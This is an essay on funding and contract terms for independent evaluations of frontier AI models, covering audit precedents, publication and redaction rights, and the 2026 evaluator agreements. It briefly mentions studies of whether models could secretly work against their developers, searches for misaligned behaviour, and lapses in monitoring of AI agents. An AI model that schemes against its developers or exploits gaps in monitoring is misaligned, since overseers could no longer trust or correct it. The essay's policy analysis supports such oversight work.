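The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Gujarat's regulator often threatened to close plants that were far over the limit or disconnect their power, but it was much gentler with those slightly over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where a bad report could lead to these severe penalties. A fund for AI evaluations might produce equally accurate reports but change very little if developers faced no consequences for bad ones.

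Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warned that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

### Why Gujarat doesn't settle who should pay

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central pool. They didn't have enough plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. With fixed pay but no assignment, plants could still choose a lenient auditor. With assignment but a low fee, an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or hand some of it back to the plant, and report whatever the plant wanted.

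Other parts of the bundle may also have mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check there. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the payments or the back-checks.

In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money for the central pool rather than levying it from the plants, so the experiment can't show how plants would behave if they had to contribute. It is good evidence for combining assigned auditors, proper pay and checks on their work, but it doesn't prove that pooled payment makes auditors honest.

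Gujarat has since adopted only some of this. The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but a court order had created the audit scheme, and the court didn't approve the changes until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not begun the on-site back-checks. 3ie helped fund the experiment, so it had little reason to understate the reform's success.

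Random assignment has spread to India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the government issued in August 2025, as Outlook Business reported. TaxTMI, a tax and legal information site, says the rules require it. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs a central or pooled fee so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. Governments may like random assignment because it costs them almost nothing, while back-checks need a budget every year.

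Back-checks would be harder for AI than for chimneys, where two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar numbers. Two AI evaluators can disagree in good faith about how to measure deception, so the second would probably have to reuse the first one's tests and inspect its records.

In the invented example, a repeat evaluation that reuses the tests might cost $850,000. Repeating four of the fund's 20 evaluations would cost $3.4 million, leaving $2.6 million of the $6 million reserve. Four new test suites at $650,000 each would use up the rest, with nothing left for staff or public reporting. So 20% is probably too little for a fund that does everything described in *Key Institutional Considerations*. Doubling the reserve to 40% would bring the total to $42 million, or 0.023% of the developers' revenue.

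### Fees that pay for a regulator

Governments already make companies pay for their own oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, is funded by a compulsory fee on those companies and on brokers. *Key Institutional Considerations* treats this as a model for collecting money. It is a good model because a company that doesn't pay faces legal action.

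But the fee funds only the overseer. Each listed company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. The levy in Illinois has the same limit.

The board has also had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly for using leaked lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had moved from the board to KPMG or hoped to. Staff at an AI fund would face the same temptation, because they would know which evaluations the fund was about to repeat and developers pay much better.

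American drug companies have paid fees for the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines since 1992. The companies still run their own clinical trials, and the fees pay officials to examine the results. An equivalent scheme for AI would pay reviewers to examine a developer's tests. This would be cheaper than new testing, but the reviewers would rely on evidence that the developer produced.

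The drug fees came with deadlines for finishing reviews. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. The agency disputed some of their data, and drugs approved close to a deadline may differ from others in ways unrelated to haste. Still, an approaching deadline could plausibly lead a reviewer to stop asking questions too soon.

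AI developers would ask for deadlines in return for paying a levy, which is reasonable because a slow evaluator could delay a product for months. The fund could agree to a date by which the evaluator must publish something, as long as the evaluator can report that its work isn't finished. If the evaluator misses the deadline, the AI system shouldn't be treated as having passed.

The European Union's Digital Services Act shows what can go wrong with a fee formula. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The calculation uses each service's average number of monthly users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court and won in September 2025.

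Meta and TikTok won on procedure. The Commission had set its method for counting users in an implementing act, but the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a different type of EU rule (Digital Policy Alert, *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission’s decision setting Meta’s supervisory fee*). The court kept the fees in force for another 12 months so that the Commission could fix the problem (Law Society of Ireland, *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*, 2025). It didn't decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside estimates of user numbers (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025).

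A company facing a $12 million levy can easily afford to sue over the formula. Legislators should therefore put the formula in the law itself and base it on figures that companies already have to report, such as audited revenue.

Profit would be a worse basis for the levy. Storyboard18's *Meta and TikTok win EU legal battle over Digital Services Act fee* (2025) gives the European fee as 0.05% of worldwide net income. A levy like that would collect nothing from an AI developer that lost money, even if it had billions of dollars in revenue.

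### A plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to taking the choice of credit rating agency away from bond issuers. In 2010, the Senate voted for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a new board assign agencies to complex products such as mortgage securities. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, but they could not have chosen which agency gave the first one.

The final Dodd-Frank Act instead directed the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The Commission published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never adopted an assignment system. Critics had argued that investors might treat the board's choice as an official endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well.

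An AI fund could address the complaint about quality by giving more work to evaluators whose past work holds up when checked, as *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends. The delay is a more important warning, because if a law requires audits now and leaves the assignment of auditors for later study, an assignment system may never be adopted, especially once developers and evaluators have comfortable relationships to defend.

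A regulator can also choose the evaluator without a fund. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays. It can also let the firm appoint the reviewer. Reviews of this kind would suit an occasional investigation of one AI developer better than routine testing, because somebody has to notice a problem before the regulator orders one.

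### Company money in other hands

Companies have sometimes voluntarily given up control of money. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta funded the board by putting an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust, so it couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. The trust's company holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before a contract ends.

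The arrangement protects the board well until the money runs out. Meta tops up the trust from time to time, and the board can't continue without those payments. A fund would need an endowment to avoid this problem entirely. At a hypothetical return of 4% a year, a $900 million endowment would produce $36 million annually. The 12 developers could afford the $900 million, which is 0.5% of their combined revenue for one year, but it's hard to imagine them agreeing to it.

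The Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors. The EPA regulates the industry's products, but because both sponsors fund the research, neither can easily dismiss a finding as the work of the other's paid experts.

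This is probably the most encouraging precedent, although the institute has an easier job. It studies pollutants that many companies' engines produce, so a bad result doesn't single out one sponsor, whereas a bad report on a particular AI model would single out its developer. The institute also depends on continued funding from both government and industry, and either could lose interest.

Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from boiler inspection in Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies. Those owners had a strong reason to pay, because a faulty boiler could destroy their own premises. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, so developers have less reason to set up something similar without a law.

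The AI Safety Fund is the closest example in AI of developers paying into a common fund. It began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors, enough to pay for six of the hypothetical evaluations. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed it at first. The fund shows that competitors can jointly fund safety research, but funding research grants is much easier for a developer to accept than an assigned evaluator who may publish unfavorable findings about its model.

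### Could developers capture the fund?

In the invented example, one developer supplies a third of the $36 million. If contributions were voluntary, it could threaten to leave, and its departure would force the fund to cut about seven of its 20 evaluations. A compulsory levy removes that threat, but the developer could still lobby the legislature for a lower rate or for committee members who share its views.

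Capture would also do more damage here than in a market, because a captured committee could weaken the reports on all 12 companies, whereas a developer's cosy relationship with its own evaluator affects only the reports on that developer. *Key Institutional Considerations* offers sensible protections, including fixed terms, rules on when members must stand aside, and a bar on companies voting on assignments. But the best protection is probably to keep some evaluators that don't need the fund. If METR continues to rely on donations, it can test the same models and report what the fund's evaluators have missed.

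### Would assignment take too long?

*Key Institutional Considerations* notes that leading developers release models about two months apart on average. If bidding and appeals took eight weeks for each model, the next model would be out before anyone had started testing the previous one.

Instead of holding a new contest for each model, the fund could assign an evaluator to a developer for two years, before any particular model is ready, and go through the eight weeks once. The evaluator would already know the developer's systems when a new model arrived and could start straight away. Duflo and colleagues make a similar suggestion for industries where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

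Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate between developers because a longer assignment gives the evaluator's staff more time to become friends with the people they are assessing. The evaluator can reuse the $650,000 test suite at the next developer, but some of what its staff learned about the previous developer will no longer be useful.

### Are there enough evaluators?

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the sample. AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide, and only a handful of them can test for something like biological weapons risk. If three organisations are qualified and two have ties to the developer, the committee has only one left to choose from.

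Even then, a fund makes some difference. A developer that will get SecureBio whatever it does can't punish SecureBio by hiring someone else. The fund can also let several small evaluators bid together, with one of them responsible for the result.

Money alone won't fix the shortage quickly. If a new fund ordered 20 evaluations from organisations that only had the staff for ten, much of the $30 million would go into higher salaries for the same people. It would be better to start with perhaps eight evaluations a year and spend more on training. A promise of steady work should also persuade some people to start new evaluation organisations, as long as they believe the fund will still exist in five years.

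### What about developers in other countries?

A government can charge foreign companies that do business in its territory. The platforms that challenged Europe's fee, for example, belonged to an American company and a Chinese one. An American levy could likewise cover any developer that sells to American customers.

A common fund couldn't collect from a foreign developer that sells nothing in the fund's country and lets people download its models free. The lost money would matter little. If developers with $30 billion of the $180 billion in revenue paid nothing, the rest would cover the $36 million by paying 0.024% of their revenue instead of 0.02%. The fund could still pay evaluators to test the downloadable models, as METR has tested DeepSeek's and Qwen's, but a developer that owes the fund nothing could refuse to let it test an unreleased model.

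## Contract terms that limit the payer's influence

A developer can influence an evaluator that it doesn't pay. METR took no fee when it and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, but OpenAI decided how many days the investigators could spend in its offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

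In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The fear is reasonable because, as one of Reuters' sources pointed out, the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks may also be intellectual property the company considers crucial.

A contract has to cover publication and access as well as money, even when a donor or a common fund pays, because the developer still owns the model.

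### How the fee is set and paid

If both sides agree beforehand on a fee that doesn't depend on the result, the developer can't pay more for a good report. Illinois and California require such fees for the audits their laws cover, and OpenAI promises them to all its outside assessors. An evaluator may still hope that a good report will win it another contract.

A fixed fee can also discourage an evaluator from following up an odd result. In the hypothetical $1.5 million evaluation, salaries cost $225,000 a month, so if the evaluator finds something suspicious in its last week and investigates for another month, it loses at least that much. In a real investigation, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis of the agents' messages used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

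The contract could set aside another $300,000 that the evaluator may spend on follow-up work without asking the developer. The evaluator should have to return whatever it doesn't use, because otherwise it would profit from ignoring odd results.

Payment in advance stops the developer from withholding money until the evaluator softens its wording. If half of a $1.5 million fee is due on delivery, the developer still owes the evaluator $750,000 when it reads the draft. But an evaluator that has already received the full fee may do careless work. A third party could instead hold the fee and release it when the evaluator delivers a complete report, whatever the report concludes.

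Free model usage needs the same protection. The developer should give the evaluator enough credits for the whole evaluation at the start. If the developer grants them week by week, it can slow down an investigation that is going badly for it.

### Limits on other ties

Limiting the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one client makes losing that client less harmful. The evaluator in the earlier example earned $6 million a year, half of it from one developer. A 20% limit would allow only $1.2 million from that developer, which wouldn't cover a single $1.5 million evaluation. To accept one such job a year, the evaluator would need a total income of $7.5 million.

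A new firm would struggle to keep each client below 20% of its income, so the limit might start at 50% and fall over several years. It should count credits at their list price. If model usage triples and the developer supplies it free, the evaluation is worth $2.1 million, and the evaluator needs $10.5 million in income to stay within 20%. The limit protects an evaluator only from dependence on individual clients, since five developers could each supply 20% of its income and leave it entirely dependent on the industry.

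A ban on evaluators holding equity in the developer prevents them from profiting when its value rises. The ban should also stop developers from owning evaluators. Mowshowitz mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its new assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A contract could forbid such a purchase for two years after the evaluator's last report, so that the evaluator is not assessing a likely buyer.

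The prospect of a job in the industry creates a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator's employee can join the developer or one of its competitors, like those in nuclear power, bank supervision and financial auditing. They acknowledge that this would make it harder to recruit evaluators, and there are already too few.

A ban on advisory work for the same client prevents evaluators from judging their own advice. It also removes consulting fees that could be much larger than the fee for the evaluation. The ban shouldn't stop an evaluator from telling a developer about a flaw. METR found a bug that left some activity by Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. If Anthropic had paid METR to redesign the monitoring, METR would have been a poor choice to assess it afterwards.

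The ban on selling consulting to developers has to cover an evaluator's parent company too. Accenture owns Faculty, so a ban that applied only to Faculty would let a developer buy any amount of consulting from the rest of Accenture.

### The right to publish

The right to publish prevents a developer from burying a report. OpenAI's older contracts gave evaluators a weak version of this right. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) quotes terms that let an evaluator use its work for research or education but required OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator published anything. The quoted terms defined confidential information to include the evaluator's own results from an unreleased model and the terms of the contract itself.

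One of the excerpts ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then several newer models will have replaced the tested one. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing publication.

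A stronger contract would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out errors and request redactions. The evaluator would then publish its findings even if the developer disliked them. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of model use was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. A developer with a right of approval could have kept a review like that private.

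Charnock and colleagues also consider an "exit clause", which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the evaluation. This might persuade a reluctant developer to let evaluators in. Suspicious readers would assume that blocked findings were unfavorable, but others might be reassured that an evaluation took place at all. The paper instead recommends guarantees that developers can't block publication.

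### Redactions that readers can see

An evaluator that is free to publish may still have to remove so much that readers can't follow its argument. The contract should therefore list what the developer can redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed allowing redactions of material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable.

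News that a model is unsafe will usually hurt its sales, so a developer could redact many unfavourable findings as "commercially sensitive". The ban on redacting unfavourable findings has to apply even to commercially sensitive ones.

Readers also need to know when something is missing and whether it matters. METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* drew on nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR didn't need their approval to publish the report. But the report leaves out some supporting context, and METR didn't mark every omission. It would be better for evaluators to mark each redaction with its category and state whether the missing material affects their conclusions.

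### When the developer ends the work early

Protection against early termination matters most to an evaluator that takes no fee, because access is the main thing the developer can take away. Requiring the developer to pay the full fee if it ends the work early protects a commercial evaluator's finances, but it doesn't discourage the developer from ending the work, because the developer would owe the $1.5 million either way. If a bad report would cost the developer $2 million in sales, the developer would gain by stopping the evaluator in the last week.

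The evaluator's right to publish has to survive the end of the contract, so that a developer can't avoid an embarrassing report by ending the evaluation. The evaluator should be able to keep its notes under secure conditions, publish what it found, and state when and why the developer withdrew access. The developer can still prevent the evaluator from finding anything more.

A developer can also keep the contract but deny the evaluator access to a particular system. Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to agree in advance on the evaluator's access to systems, documents and staff, and on a procedure for requesting more. Their benchmark is the access that the developer gives its own senior staff who do similar work. They also suggest that the developer promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, because an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may test less or soften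 its conclusions.

An evaluation that ends on schedule can still leave questions unanswered, and the developer then decides whether to extend it. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, like that of the inspectors who work permanently at American nuclear plants. Evaluators who stay permanently are more likely to befriend the developer's staff, so colleagues who work elsewhere should regularly review the evaluators' findings. A developer that decides each time whether to invite an evaluator may do so mainly when it expects good results. If a continuous presence isn't possible, the contract could therefore entitle the evaluator to return after a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities.

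### What AEF-1 and Brundage's rules add

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard addresses some of the same issues. Charnock and colleagues, citing the Forum, say that to be independent, evaluators should at minimum have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and refuse payments or other rewards that depend on the result.

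These conditions closely match the terms on fees and publication. The rule on commercial ties could also cover equity, consulting and dependence on one client, but a contract would have to define "significant", for example as 20% of annual income.

SecureBio follows AEF-1 and says in its own principles that developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It also tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio can withhold dangerous biological information itself, so it doesn't need to give a developer the right to redact across the whole report.

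AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator can't force a developer to accept its terms. But the few evaluators qualified to test for biological weapons risk would have some bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum terms, because a developer couldn't find a qualified evaluator that would accept less.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, proposes standard terms of engagement for the same reason. It also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. An auditor who has just left a developer may be as reluctant to criticise it as one who hopes to work there.

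Disclosure makes the other rules easier to check. The paper also recommends sending unredacted reports to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, so that passages too sensitive to publish can still reach people able to act on them. It urges people to look for alternatives to payment by the assessed company, which suggests that its authors don't expect contract terms to solve the whole problem. They include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would benefit from stronger rights for evaluators but also know which rights evaluators lack.

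### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those at the highest level have similar publication rights, and their access is like an employee's. METR was the only evaluator at that level in October 2026.

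OpenAI's agreements of 16 November vary from one assessor to another. The table sets out the main terms of both companies' agreements.

| Agreement | Money and credits | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic pays | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended | More limited rights than METR's |
| Anthropic and METR | METR takes no fee | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
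| Anthropic and SecureBio | Not stated | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Fee not stated; OpenAI supplies computing | Six people spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions whose effects Apollo can explain |
| OpenAI and METR | METR takes no fee | Search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
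| OpenAI and Transluce | Fee not stated; OpenAI supplies computing | Six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Study of models' inner workings during training | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or credits. METR accepts only the credits, but the terms that Mowshowitz quotes don't show whether the other three accepted payment, which *Frontier AI Auditing* would require them to disclose.

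Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it. The evaluator Faculty doesn't meet the second condition, because Anthropic pays for its work. Faculty also has more limited publication rights than METR, which doesn't depend on Anthropic for money.

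METR's agreement with Anthropic does much better on the list. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

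SecureBio is in a weaker position. Its principles forbid developers from removing an unfavourable result, but Anthropic can refuse to approve the whole report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has stronger publication terms than SecureBio's with Anthropic. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are weaker for what Apollo learns from talking to staff. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

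This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, which is fair. But it also lets OpenAI withhold both the logs that would prove a claim and its own confirmation. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not how serious it was.

In its first assessment, METR can set its own priorities and design its own tests, but its agreement with OpenAI limits it to one training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce can examine unreleased models, but the public won't see its results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

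Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug and align models during training, which looks more like advice than independent evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. The work therefore may not count as an outside check on whether those models are safe.

### Do OpenAI's terms meet its pledge?

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short of it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team can speak to. It also notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's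 announcement confirms those terms.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with something embarrassing to report would probably stay quiet.

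Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap, because testing a model's behaviour doesn't show whether managers ignored a warning about it.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that evaluators need an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The researchers may be angry about being fired, but they know how OpenAI dealt with evaluators before the agreements.

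OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations don't yet have standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also connected the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord.

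The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they don't provide employee-like access. The lack of a standard is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI argues more convincingly that a limited first round can still find real problems, particularly since Apollo and METR will work with unreleased models and training records that outsiders rarely see.

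OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and let Transluce see how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI's promise to deepen access will be easier to believe if it also lets Transluce publish what it learns about models used only inside the company.

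## How the cost of access decides who gets assessed and who learns the result

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in autumn 2026 cover two of the richest AI companies. A developer with thirty employees is unlikely to have six people from METR in its office, and a university group or a hospital can't bargain for access the way METR does.

### The same bill for companies of different sizes

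An evaluation isn't much cheaper for a small developer, since the evaluator still needs experts, tests and lawyers. A hypothetical $1.5 million evaluation would cost 0.0025% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $60 billion, 0.25% for one that earns $600 million and 15% for one that earns $10 million.

A large developer also pays less per model. If it releases four models a year and the evaluator uses one test suite for all of them, the average is about $1.0 million per model. A small developer with a single model pays the full $1.5 million. If the evaluator already has a suitable suite, the small developer pays $850,000, which is still 8.5% of its revenue.

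Giving outside evaluators access also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a developer may have nobody with the experience or time to set up the necessary security measures. They suggest a dedicated liaison, who would be about 3% of the workforce at a company of thirty.

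If customers come to expect an outside report, a small developer that can't afford one will look as if it has something to hide, even if its model is excellent.

### Small companies under US audit rules

American audit law offers good evidence on how a compulsory check burdens small firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, made listed companies assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. Section 404 also required an outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

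RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces government figures from the Act's early years, when audit costs came to 1.14% of revenue for the smallest companies and 0.13% for the largest, a ratio of almost nine. In the invented AI example, the corresponding ratio between the smallest and largest developer is 6,000 because every developer pays the same price. Real evaluators would probably charge a large developer more, as accountants do, but that seems unlikely to close most of the gap.

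Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) isolated the effects of Section 404 on small firms by using a rule that let companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares delay compliance. Section 404 led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, as its designers intended. But compliance was costly and on balance lowered small firms' market value, apparently because investors thought the better accounts weren't worth the cost.

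In 2010, the US Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's attestation, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's own auditors, looked at 98 companies that outgrew an exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. One exempt biotechnology company expected its fees to double to $1 million.

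But the exemptions have also been expensive. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt firms saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. Some of those firms failed to report that their controls were ineffective and didn't fix them, which lowered their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. The misreporting also delayed a $935 million drop in their market value. People who sold before the drop gained at the expense of those who bought, so the $935 million isn't a loss in the same sense. The lost operating performance alone was almost twice the savings. All the exempt firms shared the savings, but the losses fell on shareholders of the few that misreported.

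Other evidence against the exemption is weaker. According to GAO, exempt companies accounted for 62% of corrections to published accounts in 2023, though they make up about half of listed companies. But small companies may keep worse books whether or not they have an auditor's attestation. From 2014 to 2016, material corrections were about as common at exempt companies (2.5% a year, excluding newly listed ones) as at somewhat larger companies that weren't exempt (2.7%).

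### Which developers outsiders have tested

Money explains little about which frontier developers have had outside evaluations. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says it is also working with CAISI's British counterpart, partly on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations.

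| Developers | Known outside testing in 2025 and 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Government and private evaluators, partly before release | Time and terms of access |
| Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Meta gave METR internal information for its 2026 risk report; Microsoft and xAI have agreements with the US centre | What each company allows |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) | METR tested models from all three after release; the US centre tested DeepSeek's | No known access to unreleased models |
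| Small developers | Mostly public benchmarks | Cost, and evaluators' lack of interest |

An agreement to test isn't a published result, so the second row may look better than it should.

We can separate cost from unwillingness by asking what would change if a donor offered to pay. Almost nothing would change for the companies in the first two rows, because any of them could easily find $1.5 million. Time is a bigger constraint than money. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

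Anyone could download the Chinese models, so neither cost nor the developers' unwillingness kept evaluators from testing them. The US centre evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, and Doolpa (2026), a technology site, mentions another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026. These tests can't show what the companies' unreleased models can do or whether company managers act on warnings.

Funding would help small developers, but it might not be enough to get their models evaluated. An evaluator with fifty employees will choose the most capable models, because testing a model weaker than last year's leaders is unlikely to reveal a new danger. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it would miss a small model that is poor at most things and very good at designing proteins.

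### What a small research group can afford

Academics and independent researchers often want to test the big developers' models but can't pay for it. Developers have tried to help by giving them free access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in credits per project.

A $1,000 grant of credits is plenty for a study that asks a model thousands of short questions, but it covers little testing of AI agents. At Epoch AI's limit of $300 per attempt, it would pay for three attempts at problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which has 68 problems. Repeating the agent tests that Kapoor and colleagues ran for $40,000 would take 40 such grants. Credits also don't pay anyone's salary.

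Researchers who pay for the public model may also get a worse answer than an invited evaluator who pays nothing. Charnock and colleagues explain that a commercial model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that query limits can leave too few results for a reliable conclusion. A developer can also replace the model halfway through a study, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

The developer can close the researcher's account, too. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and an automated system that looks for misuse can't easily distinguish the test from a real attempt. Criticizing a developer can also put an account at risk. The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him without refunding his subscription, and banned him again after he opened a new account.

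### Safe harbours and free access

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for the research, or at least to give them a fair appeal.

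The paper also criticised developers' credit programmes, because the company decides who gets in and may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. A safe harbour would protect people the company hadn't picked.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people. This would work well for a professor but badly for someone like Southen, who had no university to vouch for him. Being able to appeal a suspension to someone outside the company would suit him better.

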